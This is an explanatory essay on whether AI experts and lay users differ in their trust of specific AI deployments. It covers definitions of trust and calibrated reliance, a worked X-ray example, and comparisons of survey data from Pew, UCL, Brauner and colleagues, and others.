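# Do AI experts and lay users differ in how far they trust particular uses of AI?

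## What trust, reliance and calibration mean, and who counts as an expert

In 2024, 51 per cent of AI experts surveyed by the Pew Research Center said that today's AI would drive people around better than professional drivers. Among US adults, the share was 19 per cent (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Driving is one example of a deployment, meaning the use of an AI system for a particular task with real consequences. Do people who research or build AI differ from everyone else in how far they trust deployments? If they do, does their knowledge lead them to rely on AI more accurately, or does it only give them a different bias?

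The terms in those questions need definitions first. What people say about AI in surveys matches what they do with it less often than one might expect, and accidents and missed diagnoses result from what they do.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

Most researchers in this field start from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people work with automatic equipment. It defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a machine or another person will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or handing it the task.

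Lee and See place trust and reliance at different points in a sequence borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape the attitude of trust, the attitude shapes an intention to use the system, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow, which they often don't. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may judge that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone can also think poorly of a system and still have to use it.

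*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how far participants said on a questionnaire that they would rely on an AI adviser with how often they followed its advice when making decisions. The correlation between the two was 0.425, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the advice. The answers were related to behaviour, but predictions based on them would often be wrong.

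Trust also has an object. A passenger may trust a car's software to keep its lane but not trust the manufacturer to report its crashes. Lee and See separate trust in an institution from trust in a specific agent, and they report no reliable relation between general and specific trust. Employees' trust in a supervisor, for instance, depends on the supervisor's ability, integrity and good will, while their trust in the organisation depends on whether they feel supported and fairly treated. The distinction matters when comparing experts with the public, because an expert who trusts an AI system and a lay person who distrusts the company behind it may not disagree. The two groups hold similar views of companies. McClain and colleagues found that 55 per cent of the experts and 59 per cent of the public had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

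### Matching trust to what a system can do

Lee and See argue that people should trust a system as much as its capabilities warrant, and they call this calibrated trust. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and they give the example of an Airbus A320 crew who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. Distrust is trust that falls short of the capabilities, as when some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of their benefit.

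A person can be calibrated on average and still be wrong in most particular cases, so Lee and See add two more properties. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Someone who trusts a poor system almost as much as an excellent one has low resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to one function of a system, or to its performance at one moment. A driver who trusts the car's software on a dry motorway but takes the wheel in snow has more specific trust than one who simply trusts "the car". A question about AI in general can only measure trust of very low specificity, which is a good reason to ask about one deployment at a time.

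The same idea applies to behaviour. Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. Calibrated reliance means relying on a system when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. These definitions refer to correctness because researchers have not agreed on a proper rate of acceptance, as *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision tools for industrial work, explains. Accepting 90 per cent of a system's advice may be sensible or reckless, depending on whether that advice is right.

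### Two users and 100 X-rays

Imagine a program that reads 100 wrist X-rays and labels each one as broken or not broken. It is right on 80 and wrong on 20. Two users, Ruth and Owen, see each verdict and either accept or reject it. Since there are only two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong verdict ends up with the right one.

Ruth trusts the program more than Owen does. She accepts 80 of its verdicts and he accepts 70. Of the 70 Owen accepts, 66 are right and 4 are wrong, so he rejects 14 right verdicts and 16 wrong ones. His overreliance rate is the share of wrong verdicts that he accepts, 4 out of 20, or 20 per cent. His underreliance rate is the share of right verdicts that he rejects, 14 out of 80, or 17.5 per cent.

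Ruth's rates depend on *which* 80 verdicts she accepts. If she is good at spotting the films that the program gets wrong, she might accept 78 right verdicts and only 2 wrong ones. But suppose she has read that the program is 80 per cent accurate, concludes that she should accept 80 per cent of its verdicts, and picks them without looking at the films. On average she will then accept 64 right verdicts and 16 wrong ones.

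| | Right verdicts accepted / rejected | Wrong verdicts accepted / rejected | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | 66 / 14 | 4 / 16 | 20% | 17.5% | 82 |
| Ruth, looking at the films | 78 / 2 | 2 / 18 | 10% | 2.5% | 96 |
| Ruth, accepting at random | 64 / 16 | 16 / 4 | 80% | 20% | 68 |

Ruth trusts the program more than Owen in both versions. When she looks at the films she does better than him on both rates, and when she accepts at random she does worse on both. Her overall level of trust is identical in the two versions and even equals the program's accuracy, so it gives no clue as to which Ruth is at the desk. (The random Ruth would do better to accept everything, which would give her 80 right answers in place of 68.)

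Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of loss in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. Ruth's drop from 96 to 68 is discrimination loss. People in experiments can come close to the random Ruth. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice in 40 per cent of trials without an explanation and 38 per cent with one, an overreliance rate of about 60 per cent.

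Simple counts of this kind can't show whether Owen accepted a wrong verdict because he deferred to the program or because he would have made the same mistake alone. In many experiments, participants therefore answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Suppose Owen had done this, and had at first disagreed with the program on 40 films. He then switched to its verdict on 10 of them, 9 times rightly and once wrongly, and kept his own answer on the other 30. The other three of his 4 wrong acceptances were mistakes he had already made before seeing the advice. One formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides the number of times a person gave up a right first answer for wrong advice by the number of initial disagreements. It gives Owen an overreliance rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent from the simple count.

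In 2023, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues proposed a pair of measures for the same situation in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. The first is how often someone who starts out wrong switches when the program is right, which Owen did 9 times out of 23 (39 per cent). The second is how often someone who starts out right keeps their answer when the program is wrong, which Owen did 16 times out of 17 (94 per cent). By these measures, Owen's problem is that he sticks too often with his own wrong answers, which the simple count did not show. A change that improves one measure can also worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people switched to right advice more often when explanations contained examples than when they only listed features. But people who saw examples stood firm against wrong advice less often than people who saw no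 explanation. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the simple count, ten used the pair, and two used a third scheme, so readers have to check the denominators before comparing overreliance rates across experiments.

Another problem with all of these scores is that they depend on hindsight. If Owen could not tell a doubtful X-ray from an easy one, and read X-rays less well than the program, his best policy would be to accept all 100 verdicts. He would get 80 right but have an overreliance rate of 100 per cent. Guo and colleagues make a related objection to the usual definition. They argue that because it requires people to reject every wrong verdict, it mixes up what a person believes about the AI's accuracy with how well the person uses the information in each case. This is why the definition of calibrated reliance includes the word "likely".

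### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when Owen accepts "broken" for a sound wrist. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses what the system failed to flag. Suppose the program marked only the films on which it detected a fracture, and Ruth stopped looking at the unmarked ones. She would miss every fracture the program missed, even though she had not accepted any recommendation. Lee and See describe a similar case on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

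Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that researchers often describe overreliance as errors of commission. Counting accepted and rejected advice captures those errors but misses errors of omission. Overreliance differs from automation bias in another way. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias as deference to a system even when contradictory evidence is available. Someone who has no means of checking can accept wrong output, and so overrely, without showing automation bias.

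### AI experts, task experts and lay users

An AI expert researches or builds AI systems. A task expert, such as a radiologist, is skilled in the task that the AI assists but may not know how a neural network works. A lay user has neither kind of expertise. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI works and where it fails. It can vary within each group, and researchers measure it with a test or by asking people to rate themselves.

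Studies often don't separate these groups. Pew's "AI experts" were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024 who confirmed that their work or research related to AI. The group includes more than people who build systems, because the conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research. McClain and colleagues compared them with a random sample of US adults, which must include some nurses and lorry drivers and probably a few programmers. Neither sample isolates the task experts, who may have the best view of where a system goes wrong in practice. An AI researcher who answers a question about X-rays is a lay person in radiology.

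Unlike the surveys, which mostly compare AI experts with everybody else, the experiments mostly show how lay users behave. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay users or crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online). For the other two, they coded "domain" users and "AI" users as a single category.

Using "expert" too broadly can make findings about trust misleading. Lee and See cite an older study in which pilots trusted automation, and relied on it, more than students did. The pilots were experts in the task and were used to working with automation, but they had not built it. Familiarity could explain the difference, as Lee and See suggest, and so could the pilots' training, so the study doesn't establish that knowledge increases trust.

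They say trust rests on a system's performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody made it), which gives one reason to expect the groups to differ. An AI expert is likely to know most about process. A task expert who uses the system daily sees its performance, and a lay user may have little to go on except its reputation and its maker's announcements.

### Why a gap in a survey cannot show who is wrong

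Two patients may both believe that a hospital's X-ray program misses one fracture in twenty but disagree about whether to trust it. One finds that error rate acceptable. The other does not, having once walked on a broken ankle for a month after a doctor missed the break. They disagree about how much a failure matters, and hospital records can't show that either is mistaken. If one patient instead believed the program misses one fracture in four, they would also disagree about how often it fails, which the records could settle.

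Formal models of reliance also separate beliefs from values. Ibrahim and colleagues summarise work in which a person's decision to rely on an AI depends on how often they think it is right, how often they think they would be right themselves, and what they stand to gain or lose. The first two are beliefs that people can check against results, while the gains and losses depend partly on values. In Guo and colleagues' model, the best level of reliance maximises the expected payoff, so it can change when errors count more or less heavily, even if beliefs about accuracy stay the same. How heavily a person weighs errors also helps to set their deployment threshold, the level of performance or risk that a system must meet before it may be used for a task.

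A survey gap between experts and the public could therefore have several explanations. One group may be right about how well the AI performs and the other wrong, or both may be wrong in opposite directions. They may also agree about performance but differ in how much the failures bother them.

Pew's question about driving comes closer than most to measuring belief alone, because it asks whether AI would drive better than people. Respondents may still differ over whether "better" means fewer deaths or a smoother ride, and over whether to picture a driverless taxi or the lane-keeping in their own car. They could also say they were not sure, and those answers lower the public's 19 per cent without being mistaken.

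Checking a belief also requires a right answer to check it against. Questions about fractures and road deaths have one, but much of what people now ask chatbots may not. Ibrahim and colleagues give relationship advice and career guidance as examples, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same point about personal and moral questions. Two people who disagree about how well the AI performs on such questions may be disagreeing about what good advice is.

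## Surveys that ask AI experts and the public the same questions

AI experts and the public are hard to compare because few surveys have asked both groups the same questions. Most polls about AI survey only the public. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues point out in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that most earlier surveys of AI researchers asked for predictions, such as when machines will pass a technical milestone or how likely a catastrophe is.

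Four projects published since the start of 2025 compare AI experts with the public. McClain and colleagues put many of the same questions to 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues report the results of a University College London (UCL) survey of 4,260 AI researchers in summer 2024, which borrowed questions from polls of the British public. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by the risks and benefits they saw in AI. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, compared 76 people who research or build AI with 212 who do neither.

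| | Experts | Public | Date | Where the experts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 1,013 | 5,410 US adults | August–October 2024 | Authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, living in the US |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | UK polls from 2023 | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI papers on a preprint server, in 92 countries |
| Bao, Calice and Brossard | 2,352 | A separate public survey | Published 2025 | Corresponding authors of articles in a citation index |
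| Loakman and Lin | 76 | 212, mostly in Europe | 2025 | University email lists, social media and industry contacts |

### What each group expects from AI

Pew's broadest question was about the effect of AI on the United States over the next 20 years. Among the experts, 56 per cent expected a very or somewhat positive effect, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Fifteen per cent of the experts and 35 per cent of the public expected a negative effect.

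The public was less hostile than those figures suggest. About half of US adults took neither side, with a third expecting good and bad in equal measure and another 16 per cent not sure. McClain and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked people how AI would affect them personally. Some 76 per cent of the experts thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them, compared with 24 per cent of the public. Another 43 per cent of the public expected harm and 33 per cent did not know.

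The survey then covered ten areas of society. Each person was given only five to rate, to keep the questionnaire short, so about 500 experts and 2,700 members of the public rated each area.

| Effect of AI over 20 years (%) | Experts: positive | Public: positive | Experts: not sure | Public: not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84 | 44 | 2 | 17 |
| How people do their jobs | 73 | 23 | 1 | 13 |
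| The economy | 69 | 21 | 4 | 22 |
| School education | 61 | 24 | 3 | 19 |
| Arts and entertainment | 48 | 20 | 3 | 16 |
| The environment | 36 | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| Criminal justice | 32 | 18 | 16 | 28 |
| Personal relationships | 21 | 8 | 9 | 24 |
| News | 18 | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Elections | 11 | 9 | 9 | 23 |

(The positive shares for the environment, criminal justice and personal relationships are sums of two rounded figures and may be a point out.)

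The gap between the shares of experts and the public who expect AI to do good is about 50 percentage points for jobs and the economy, 40 for medical care and only 2 for elections. Yet ranking the ten areas by this share gives much the same order for both groups, with a correlation of about 0.92, where 1 would mean identical order. Both groups are most hopeful about medicine and have little hope for news, elections and personal relationships.

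The public answered "unsure" far more often than the experts did, which lowers the public's positive share without indicating opposition to AI. Leaving unsure respondents out of both groups gives a rough check on how much this contributes to the gap. For medical care, the positive shares become 86 per cent of experts and 53 per cent of the public, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 33. For the economy, it shrinks from 48 points to 45. Uncertainty therefore explains only a small part of the gap in these two areas.

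Experts were more likely than the public to expect AI to harm elections (61 per cent against 50), but the difference nearly disappears among people who had a view (67 per cent against 65). Experts were also more likely than the public to expect AI to benefit the environment and more likely to expect it to cause harm there (about 38 per cent against 25 for harm), because so many of the public did not answer either way.

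### Benefits divide the groups more than harms do

The UCL survey shows a similar gap on benefits in other countries. O'Donovan and colleagues took their figures for the public from a 2023 poll by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Of the researchers, 87 per cent thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the UK public. The risks were greater according to 9 per cent of the researchers and 28 per cent of the public. Both surveys also asked people to choose from a list of ways AI might improve lives. Fewer than 1 per cent of the researchers chose the option that it could not have a positive impact, compared with 36 per cent of the public.

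Researchers and the public agreed much more on the matching list of harms. The top three for both groups were disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. In fourth place, the public put worse customer service and the researchers put less social contact. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier and longer report on the same researchers, lists those shared worries among its main findings. Imagining the Digital Future's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions* found a similar overlap in the United States, where privacy was the leading worry both in a national sample and among the experts the centre canvassed. The centre called its canvassing of experts "non-scientific", so this result is weaker evidence.

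Experts and the public can rank the same harms highest without being equally worried about them. Pew's questions are more useful here because people rated how concerned they were. McClain and colleagues found that 70 per cent of experts and 66 per cent of the public were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55 per cent of each group felt that way about biased decisions. The groups differed more over what AI may do to work and relationships. Job loss worried 56 per cent of the public and 25 per cent of experts, and the loss of human connection worried 57 per cent of the public and 37 per cent of experts.

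UCL also invited its researchers to write down the one thing about AI that worried them most. The team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The most common were malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) and the effect on jobs (7 per cent). About 3 per cent of the researchers worried most about blind or careless trust in AI systems, and another 3 per cent about people using AI too much or where it isn't needed.

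O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only 3 per cent named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similar catastrophe, and see this as a corrective to the attention such risks receive. But the figure depends heavily on how they defined their categories. They counted separately worries about keeping AI aligned with human values and under control (4 per cent), advanced AI (2 per cent) and unspecified fears about safety (nearly 2 per cent). Together with existential risk, these total about 11 per cent, ignoring any overlap, which is the same share as malicious use. A person's greatest worry is also not necessarily the risk they think most probable or most serious. Nobody put the open question to the public, so the experts' answers cannot be compared with the public's.

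### Seeing high risks and high benefits at once

When a survey asks only whether AI will do more good or harm, someone who expects it to cure diseases and also destroy democracies may answer that the good and bad will balance out. Someone who expects AI to do very little may give the same answer. To tell these two people apart, the survey has to ask about risks and benefits separately.

Bao, Calice and Brossard did this with latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people who answer many questions in similar ways, without the researcher setting the groups' boundaries beforehand. *Whose AI?*, an earlier paper by Bao, Krause and colleagues, used a related method to divide a national sample of 2,700 US adults by the risks and benefits they saw. The 2025 study added the scientists, and O'Donovan and colleagues report its results as follows.

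| Profile | AI scientists (%) | Public (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6 | 4.4 |
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9 | 21.2 |
| Ambiguous | 28.8 | 45.9 |
| Sceptical | 9.5 | 25.3 |
| Indifferent | 0.2 | 3.1 |

In this study, scientists were nearly five times as likely as the public to be positive about AI, but twice as many scientists were ambivalent as were positive. The largest group among the public was the ambiguous one.

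The label "sceptical" suggests people who see high risks and few benefits. If that is right, about the same share of each group sees high risks, because sceptical and ambivalent people together make up 50 per cent of the scientists and 47 per cent of the public. Positive and ambivalent people, who see high benefits, make up 62 per cent of the scientists and 26 per cent of the public. This fits the pattern in the UCL data. It also fits Bao's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, in which US-based AI scientists and the public saw similar levels of risk but the scientists saw more benefit.

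A chapter of the dissertation has nearly the same title as the 2025 article, so the scientists may have answered the survey before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If they did, the profiles describe opinions about an earlier generation of AI.

### Practitioners who expect harm

Experts in the smallest of the four studies were the least positive about AI. Loakman and Lin asked people to rate AI's present effect on society on a five-point scale, and 46 per cent of practitioners and 83 per cent of the public rated it negatively. For the longer term, for example the next ten years, the negative shares were 51 and 77 per cent. Only 33 per cent of practitioners had a favourable long-term view, compared with 56 per cent of experts in Pew's survey.

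The gap between practitioners and the public was still large. If one person were picked at random from each group surveyed (76 practitioners and 212 members of the public), the practitioner would have given the more favourable answer about 71 per cent of the time for AI's present effect and 66 per cent for its long-term effect, counting each tie as half. These figures are calculated from the test statistic that Loakman and Lin report. If the groups did not differ, both figures would be 50 per cent.

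Given a list of areas, 56 per cent of the public and 21 per cent of practitioners thought AI brought an overall benefit to none of them. Practitioners were two to four times as likely as the public to see a benefit in research, healthcare, education, entertainment and creativity. Both groups were most negative about the reliability of information, which again matches the Pew and UCL results.

In one study, 46 per cent of practitioners were negative about AI, while only 15 per cent of the experts in another expected a negative effect. Sample size and wording both help explain the difference. Even a perfectly random sample of 76 would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and the rise from 46 to 51 per cent between the two questions amounts to about four people. Pew labelled every answer and offered "equally positive and negative" and "not sure", while Loakman and Lin labelled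 only the two ends of their scale. UCL asked how AI *could* improve lives, which almost every researcher found easy to imagine, while Loakman and Lin asked where it brings an overall benefit, a harder test.

The studies also differed in year, country and recruitment, and the published figures are not enough to separate the effects of these differences. The share of experts who are positive about AI therefore depends a great deal on who runs the survey, whom they ask and how they ask. In all four studies, though, the people closer to AI were the more hopeful group.

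### Who answered, and who did not

Researchers can survey the US public from a list of home addresses, but no such list exists for AI experts, so each team had to build one. McClain and colleagues identified 8,377 conference authors and speakers and found email addresses for 7,933. Very few responded to the first round of invitations, so the team rewrote the invitation, waited for the academic year to begin and offered a $25 gift card. The final response rate among experts was 12 per cent. UCL invited 99,516 authors and offered no incentive. It reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 people in the analysis are about 4 per cent of those invited.

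A low response rate can bias the results if the people who reply differ from those who don't. AI researchers may be more likely to open the email if they enjoy thinking about AI's place in society, or if AI alarms them. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection of this kind, but it is unknown whether it made the sample more or less favorable toward AI.

Non-response could easily change the size of the gap between experts and the public by ten points or more, but it is a poor explanation for the whole gap. For the share of all Pew's listed experts expecting a positive effect to be as low as the public's 17 per cent, only about 12 per cent of non-respondents could expect one, making them more pessimistic than the public. The UCL survey requires a less extreme assumption: the overall figure for researchers would equal the UK public's 57 per cent if 56 per cent of non-respondents thought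 that benefits matched or outweighed risks. Non-respondents would then have almost the same opinions as the UK public, which seems unlikely for people who publish AI papers.

Pew's survey of the public also has a low cumulative response rate, 3 per cent, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Pew reduced the risk of bias by starting with a random sample and weighting the answers, counting some people more heavily so that the sample matches the population in age, education, race and other respects. It could not weight the experts' answers because nobody knows the makeup of the whole population of AI experts.

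The expert figures therefore depend on who replied. In Pew's sample, 74 per cent were men, 40 per cent were students and 66 per cent worked at a college or university. In UCL's, 81 per cent were men and 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations. The gender imbalance matters because 63 per cent of Pew's male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 per cent of the female experts. Weighting men and women equally would lower the overall expert figure from 56 per cent to about 50, which is still three times the public's share. Female experts were also three times as likely to be positive as women in general (12 per cent).

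The UCL comparison is also limited because its researchers worked around the world, with a quarter in the United States and 11 per cent in the UK, while the public figures cover only the UK. The researchers also answered about a year after the public did. UCL found no substantial differences between its UK-based researchers and the rest on the main issues, which eases the concern about location but not the one about timing. O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading the comparisons too precisely.

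Loakman and Lin have no response rate because they had no list of people to invite. They recruited through university mailing lists, Reddit and SurveySwap, a website where people answer one another's questionnaires, and encouraged participants to pass the survey on. Among the public, 30 per cent worked in technology outside AI, but their answers did not differ significantly from other people's. Loakman and Lin criticise Pew for relying on a survey panel, which they say produces a substantial response bias. But Pew chose its panel members at random, and letting participants select themselves, as Loakman and Lin did, is usually a more serious problem.

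The percentages in Loakman and Lin describe the people who took part and should not be taken to represent practitioners or the public in general. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives an example of how much self-selection can distort results. In an online poll that anyone could join, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3 per cent.

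### Expecting good effects is different from trusting a system

The headline questions in these surveys measure whether people expect AI to be good for something, not whether they trust it in the sense of expecting a system to do a task acceptably. A person can trust AI to produce a convincing fake video of a politician and therefore expect it to be bad for elections. Someone else may expect AI to improve medicine by speeding up drug discovery but still refuse to let a program read their own scan.

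Pew found that 39 per cent of experts expected AI to reduce the overall number of jobs in the United States, compared with 64 per cent of the public. But experts were more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for lorry drivers (62 per cent, compared with 33 per cent) and for lawyers (38 per cent, compared with 23 per cent). The most likely reason for the result on lorry drivers is that more experts believe AI can drive. Adding up the "positive" answers would hide this higher opinion of the technology, because here it leads to a bleaker forecast.

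Only one question put to both groups in the four studies uses the word "trust". McClain and colleagues asked whether AI would ever reach a point where respondents would trust it to make important decisions for them. Among experts, 51 per cent said yes and 33 per cent said no, compared with 13 per cent and 63 per cent of the public. The 38-point gap in yes answers is about as wide as the gap over AI's effect on the country. But the question specifies neither the decision nor the date, so it measures trust of very low specificity, in Lee and See's terms. One respondent may have pictured an investment choice next year and another a cancer treatment in 2050.

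UCL asked AI researchers a question previously put to the British public, which deals more directly with what people require before they trust an AI system. Respondents had to weigh the accuracy of an AI's decisions against an explanation of how it makes them. On average, the researchers cared less about explanations than the public did.

Experts and the public may not mean the same thing by "AI". In the Pew survey, 79 per cent of experts thought that people in the United States interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 27 per cent of US adults said that they did so themselves. Many experts would count the software that filters email and ranks social media posts as AI, while some of the public presumably did not. Some researchers, including Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, have reduced this problem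 by asking narrower questions.

### Public opinion in 2026

Since 2021, Pew has asked US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. McClain and colleagues report the figures up to 2024, and Roser reports the latest.

| US adults (%) | More excited | More concerned | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18 | 37 | 45 |
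| December 2022 | 15 | 38 | 46 |
| August 2023 | 10 | 52 | 36 |
| August 2024 | 11 | 51 | 38 |
| June 2026 | 9 | 52 | 37 |

Public concern jumped between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the months after ChatGPT appeared, and has barely moved since. The 2021 question had slightly different wording, but Pew treats the results as one series. In 2024, 11 per cent of the public were more excited than concerned, compared with 47 per cent of the experts. The public figure is about the same two years later.

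Roser compared the 2026 Pew survey with four others that also used random samples. In all five, more people answered negatively than positively, though the gap varied with the wording. People often choose a middle answer when one is offered, which lowers both the positive and negative shares. Only 9 per cent took the positive view in both the Pew survey and a Gallup survey in May. In a Quinnipiac poll in March, 34 per cent thought AI would do more good than harm and 55 per cent thought the opposite. In an Ipsos poll in October, 17 per cent said AI was extremely bad for society and 2 per cent said it was extremely good.

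Pew found this worry in both parties, with 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans more concerned than excited about AI. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found milder views among 2,519 US adults surveyed in October 2025. They saw both risks and benefits in AI, much as a 2022 sample had. People can give mixed answers when asked to list what may go well and what may go badly. When asked which feeling is stronger, they must choose one or say that the two are equal, and about half now choose concern.

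There is no comparable series of figures for experts. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual collection of data about AI, still uses Pew's 2024 answers to compare the two groups' views of AI's effect on society. That suggests Pew has not repeated its expert survey, although someone else may have. Loakman and Lin questioned practitioners in 2025, but these were different people recruited in a different way, so we cannot tell from their lower hopes whether experts have changed their minds. The experts' 47 per cent dates from the autumn of 2024, and AI systems have changed far more since then than the public's answers have.

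## How the gap changes from one use of AI to another

Pew's ten areas of society are broad. "Medical care", for example, covers both a program that reads a scan and one that decides who gets an operation. Brauner and colleagues gave AI experts and the German public the same 71 short, more specific scenarios, each completing a sentence about what AI will do in ten years' time.

### Seventy-one scenarios

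Some of the scenarios are uses of AI, such as making medical diagnoses or political decisions. Others are effects on society (AI creates many jobs) or speculation (AI destroys humanity). The 119 academic experts and 1,100 members of the public each rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios. They rated how likely each scenario was to happen within ten years, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative if it came true. Brauner and colleagues call the last rating "value". The scales had six points and no neutral option, and the team converted the answers to run from −100 to +100, so one step on the original scale equals 40 points.

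| Average over all scenarios | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Personal risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

Experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did, and viewed them less negatively. The negative averages for value mean little on their own, because they depend on which scenarios were listed, and the list includes the end of humanity. The differences between the groups mean more, but they are small. The largest, for benefit, is about half a step on the scale. Going by the published test statistics, being an expert accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in people's average benefit ratings and 2 per cent for value, so two Germans picked at random will often differ by more than the two groups' averages do.

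Calling all 119 respondents experts is also generous. Of these, 57 described themselves as experts or recognised authorities in AI, 51 as well informed and 11 as having only basic knowledge. Brauner and colleagues recruited them by contacting about 450 researchers, partly through their own networks, and encouraging them to pass the survey on. Most of the 119 lived in Germany. Half were under 37, while half of the public sample were over 50.

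None of the four questions asks about trust directly, though value comes closest to asking whether someone would accept a deployment.

### How each group weighs risk against benefit

Brauner and colleagues examined how a person's average risk and benefit ratings relate to the value they see in AI. They used regression, which finds the equation that best predicts one rating from others.

| | Experts | Public |
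|---|---|---|
| Effect of perceived risk on value | −0.195 | −0.361 |
| Effect of perceived benefit on value | 0.623 | 0.703 |

If two experts see the same benefits in AI but one rates its risks 50 points higher, the equation predicts that that expert will rate AI's value about 10 points lower. For two members of the public, the predicted difference is 18 points. Perceived benefit has about the same effect in both groups, so it counts about three times as much as perceived risk among experts and about twice as much among the public.

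Almost all of the average gap between experts and the public comes from how much risk and benefit each group sees, not from the public giving risk more weight. Putting the public's average ratings for risk and benefit into the experts' equation, which reflects how experts weigh the two, gives a predicted value of −20, almost exactly the public's actual average.

The difference in weights also disappears when scenarios are compared instead of people. In an appendix, Brauner and colleagues test whether riskier scenarios get lower value ratings. Risk has nearly the same effect for experts (−0.483) as for the public (−0.504), and benefit has slightly more effect for experts (0.795 against 0.710). Members of the public who worry about AI in general tend to think badly of it in general, and this is less true of experts. But when comparing uses, both groups mark down the risky ones about equally.

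### Eight deployments side by side

The two groups' value ratings also put the scenarios in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.86 across the 71 scenarios. Loakman and Lin likewise found that practitioners and the public picked out similar areas as good or bad. But the gap between the groups varies a great deal from one scenario to another.

| In ten years, AI… | Risk: experts / public | Benefit: experts / public | Value: experts / public | Gap in value |
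|---|---|---|---|---|
| decides on medical treatments | 13 / 46 | 55 / 6 | 39 / −15 | 54 |
| flies aircraft, including take-off and landing | −13 / 37 | 49 / 14 | 44 / −7 | 51 |
| drives cars | −11 / 36 | 55 / 22 | 50 / 4 | 46 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 5 / 21 | 54 / 32 | 61 / 16 | 45 |
| administers justice | 40 / 65 | 22 / −26 | −12 / −43 | 31 |
| decides on hiring, promotion and dismissal | 56 / 58 | −2 / −30 | −22 / −46 | 24 |
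| makes political decisions | 55 / 63 | −5 / −31 | −29 / −50 | 21 |
| determines warfare | 72 / 66 | 1 / −23 | −45 / −51 | 5 |

These figures are uncertain because 119 experts rated only 15 scenarios each, which leaves about 25 expert ratings per scenario, compared with about 230 from the public. Chance alone could easily move an expert average by 20 points in either direction. The gaps of 45 points or more are too large to dismiss as chance, but the gap for political decisions is borderline and the one for warfare could be zero.

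Whether experts and the public agree about a use of AI depends on whether agreement means rating it on the same side of zero or giving it similar ratings. Brauner and colleagues describe medical diagnosis as a point of agreement, and legal and political decisions as points of tension. Both groups rate diagnosis positively and legal and political decisions negatively, but the gap between their ratings is wider for diagnosis than for either of the other two. The gap for diagnosis is one of the ten largest in the survey.

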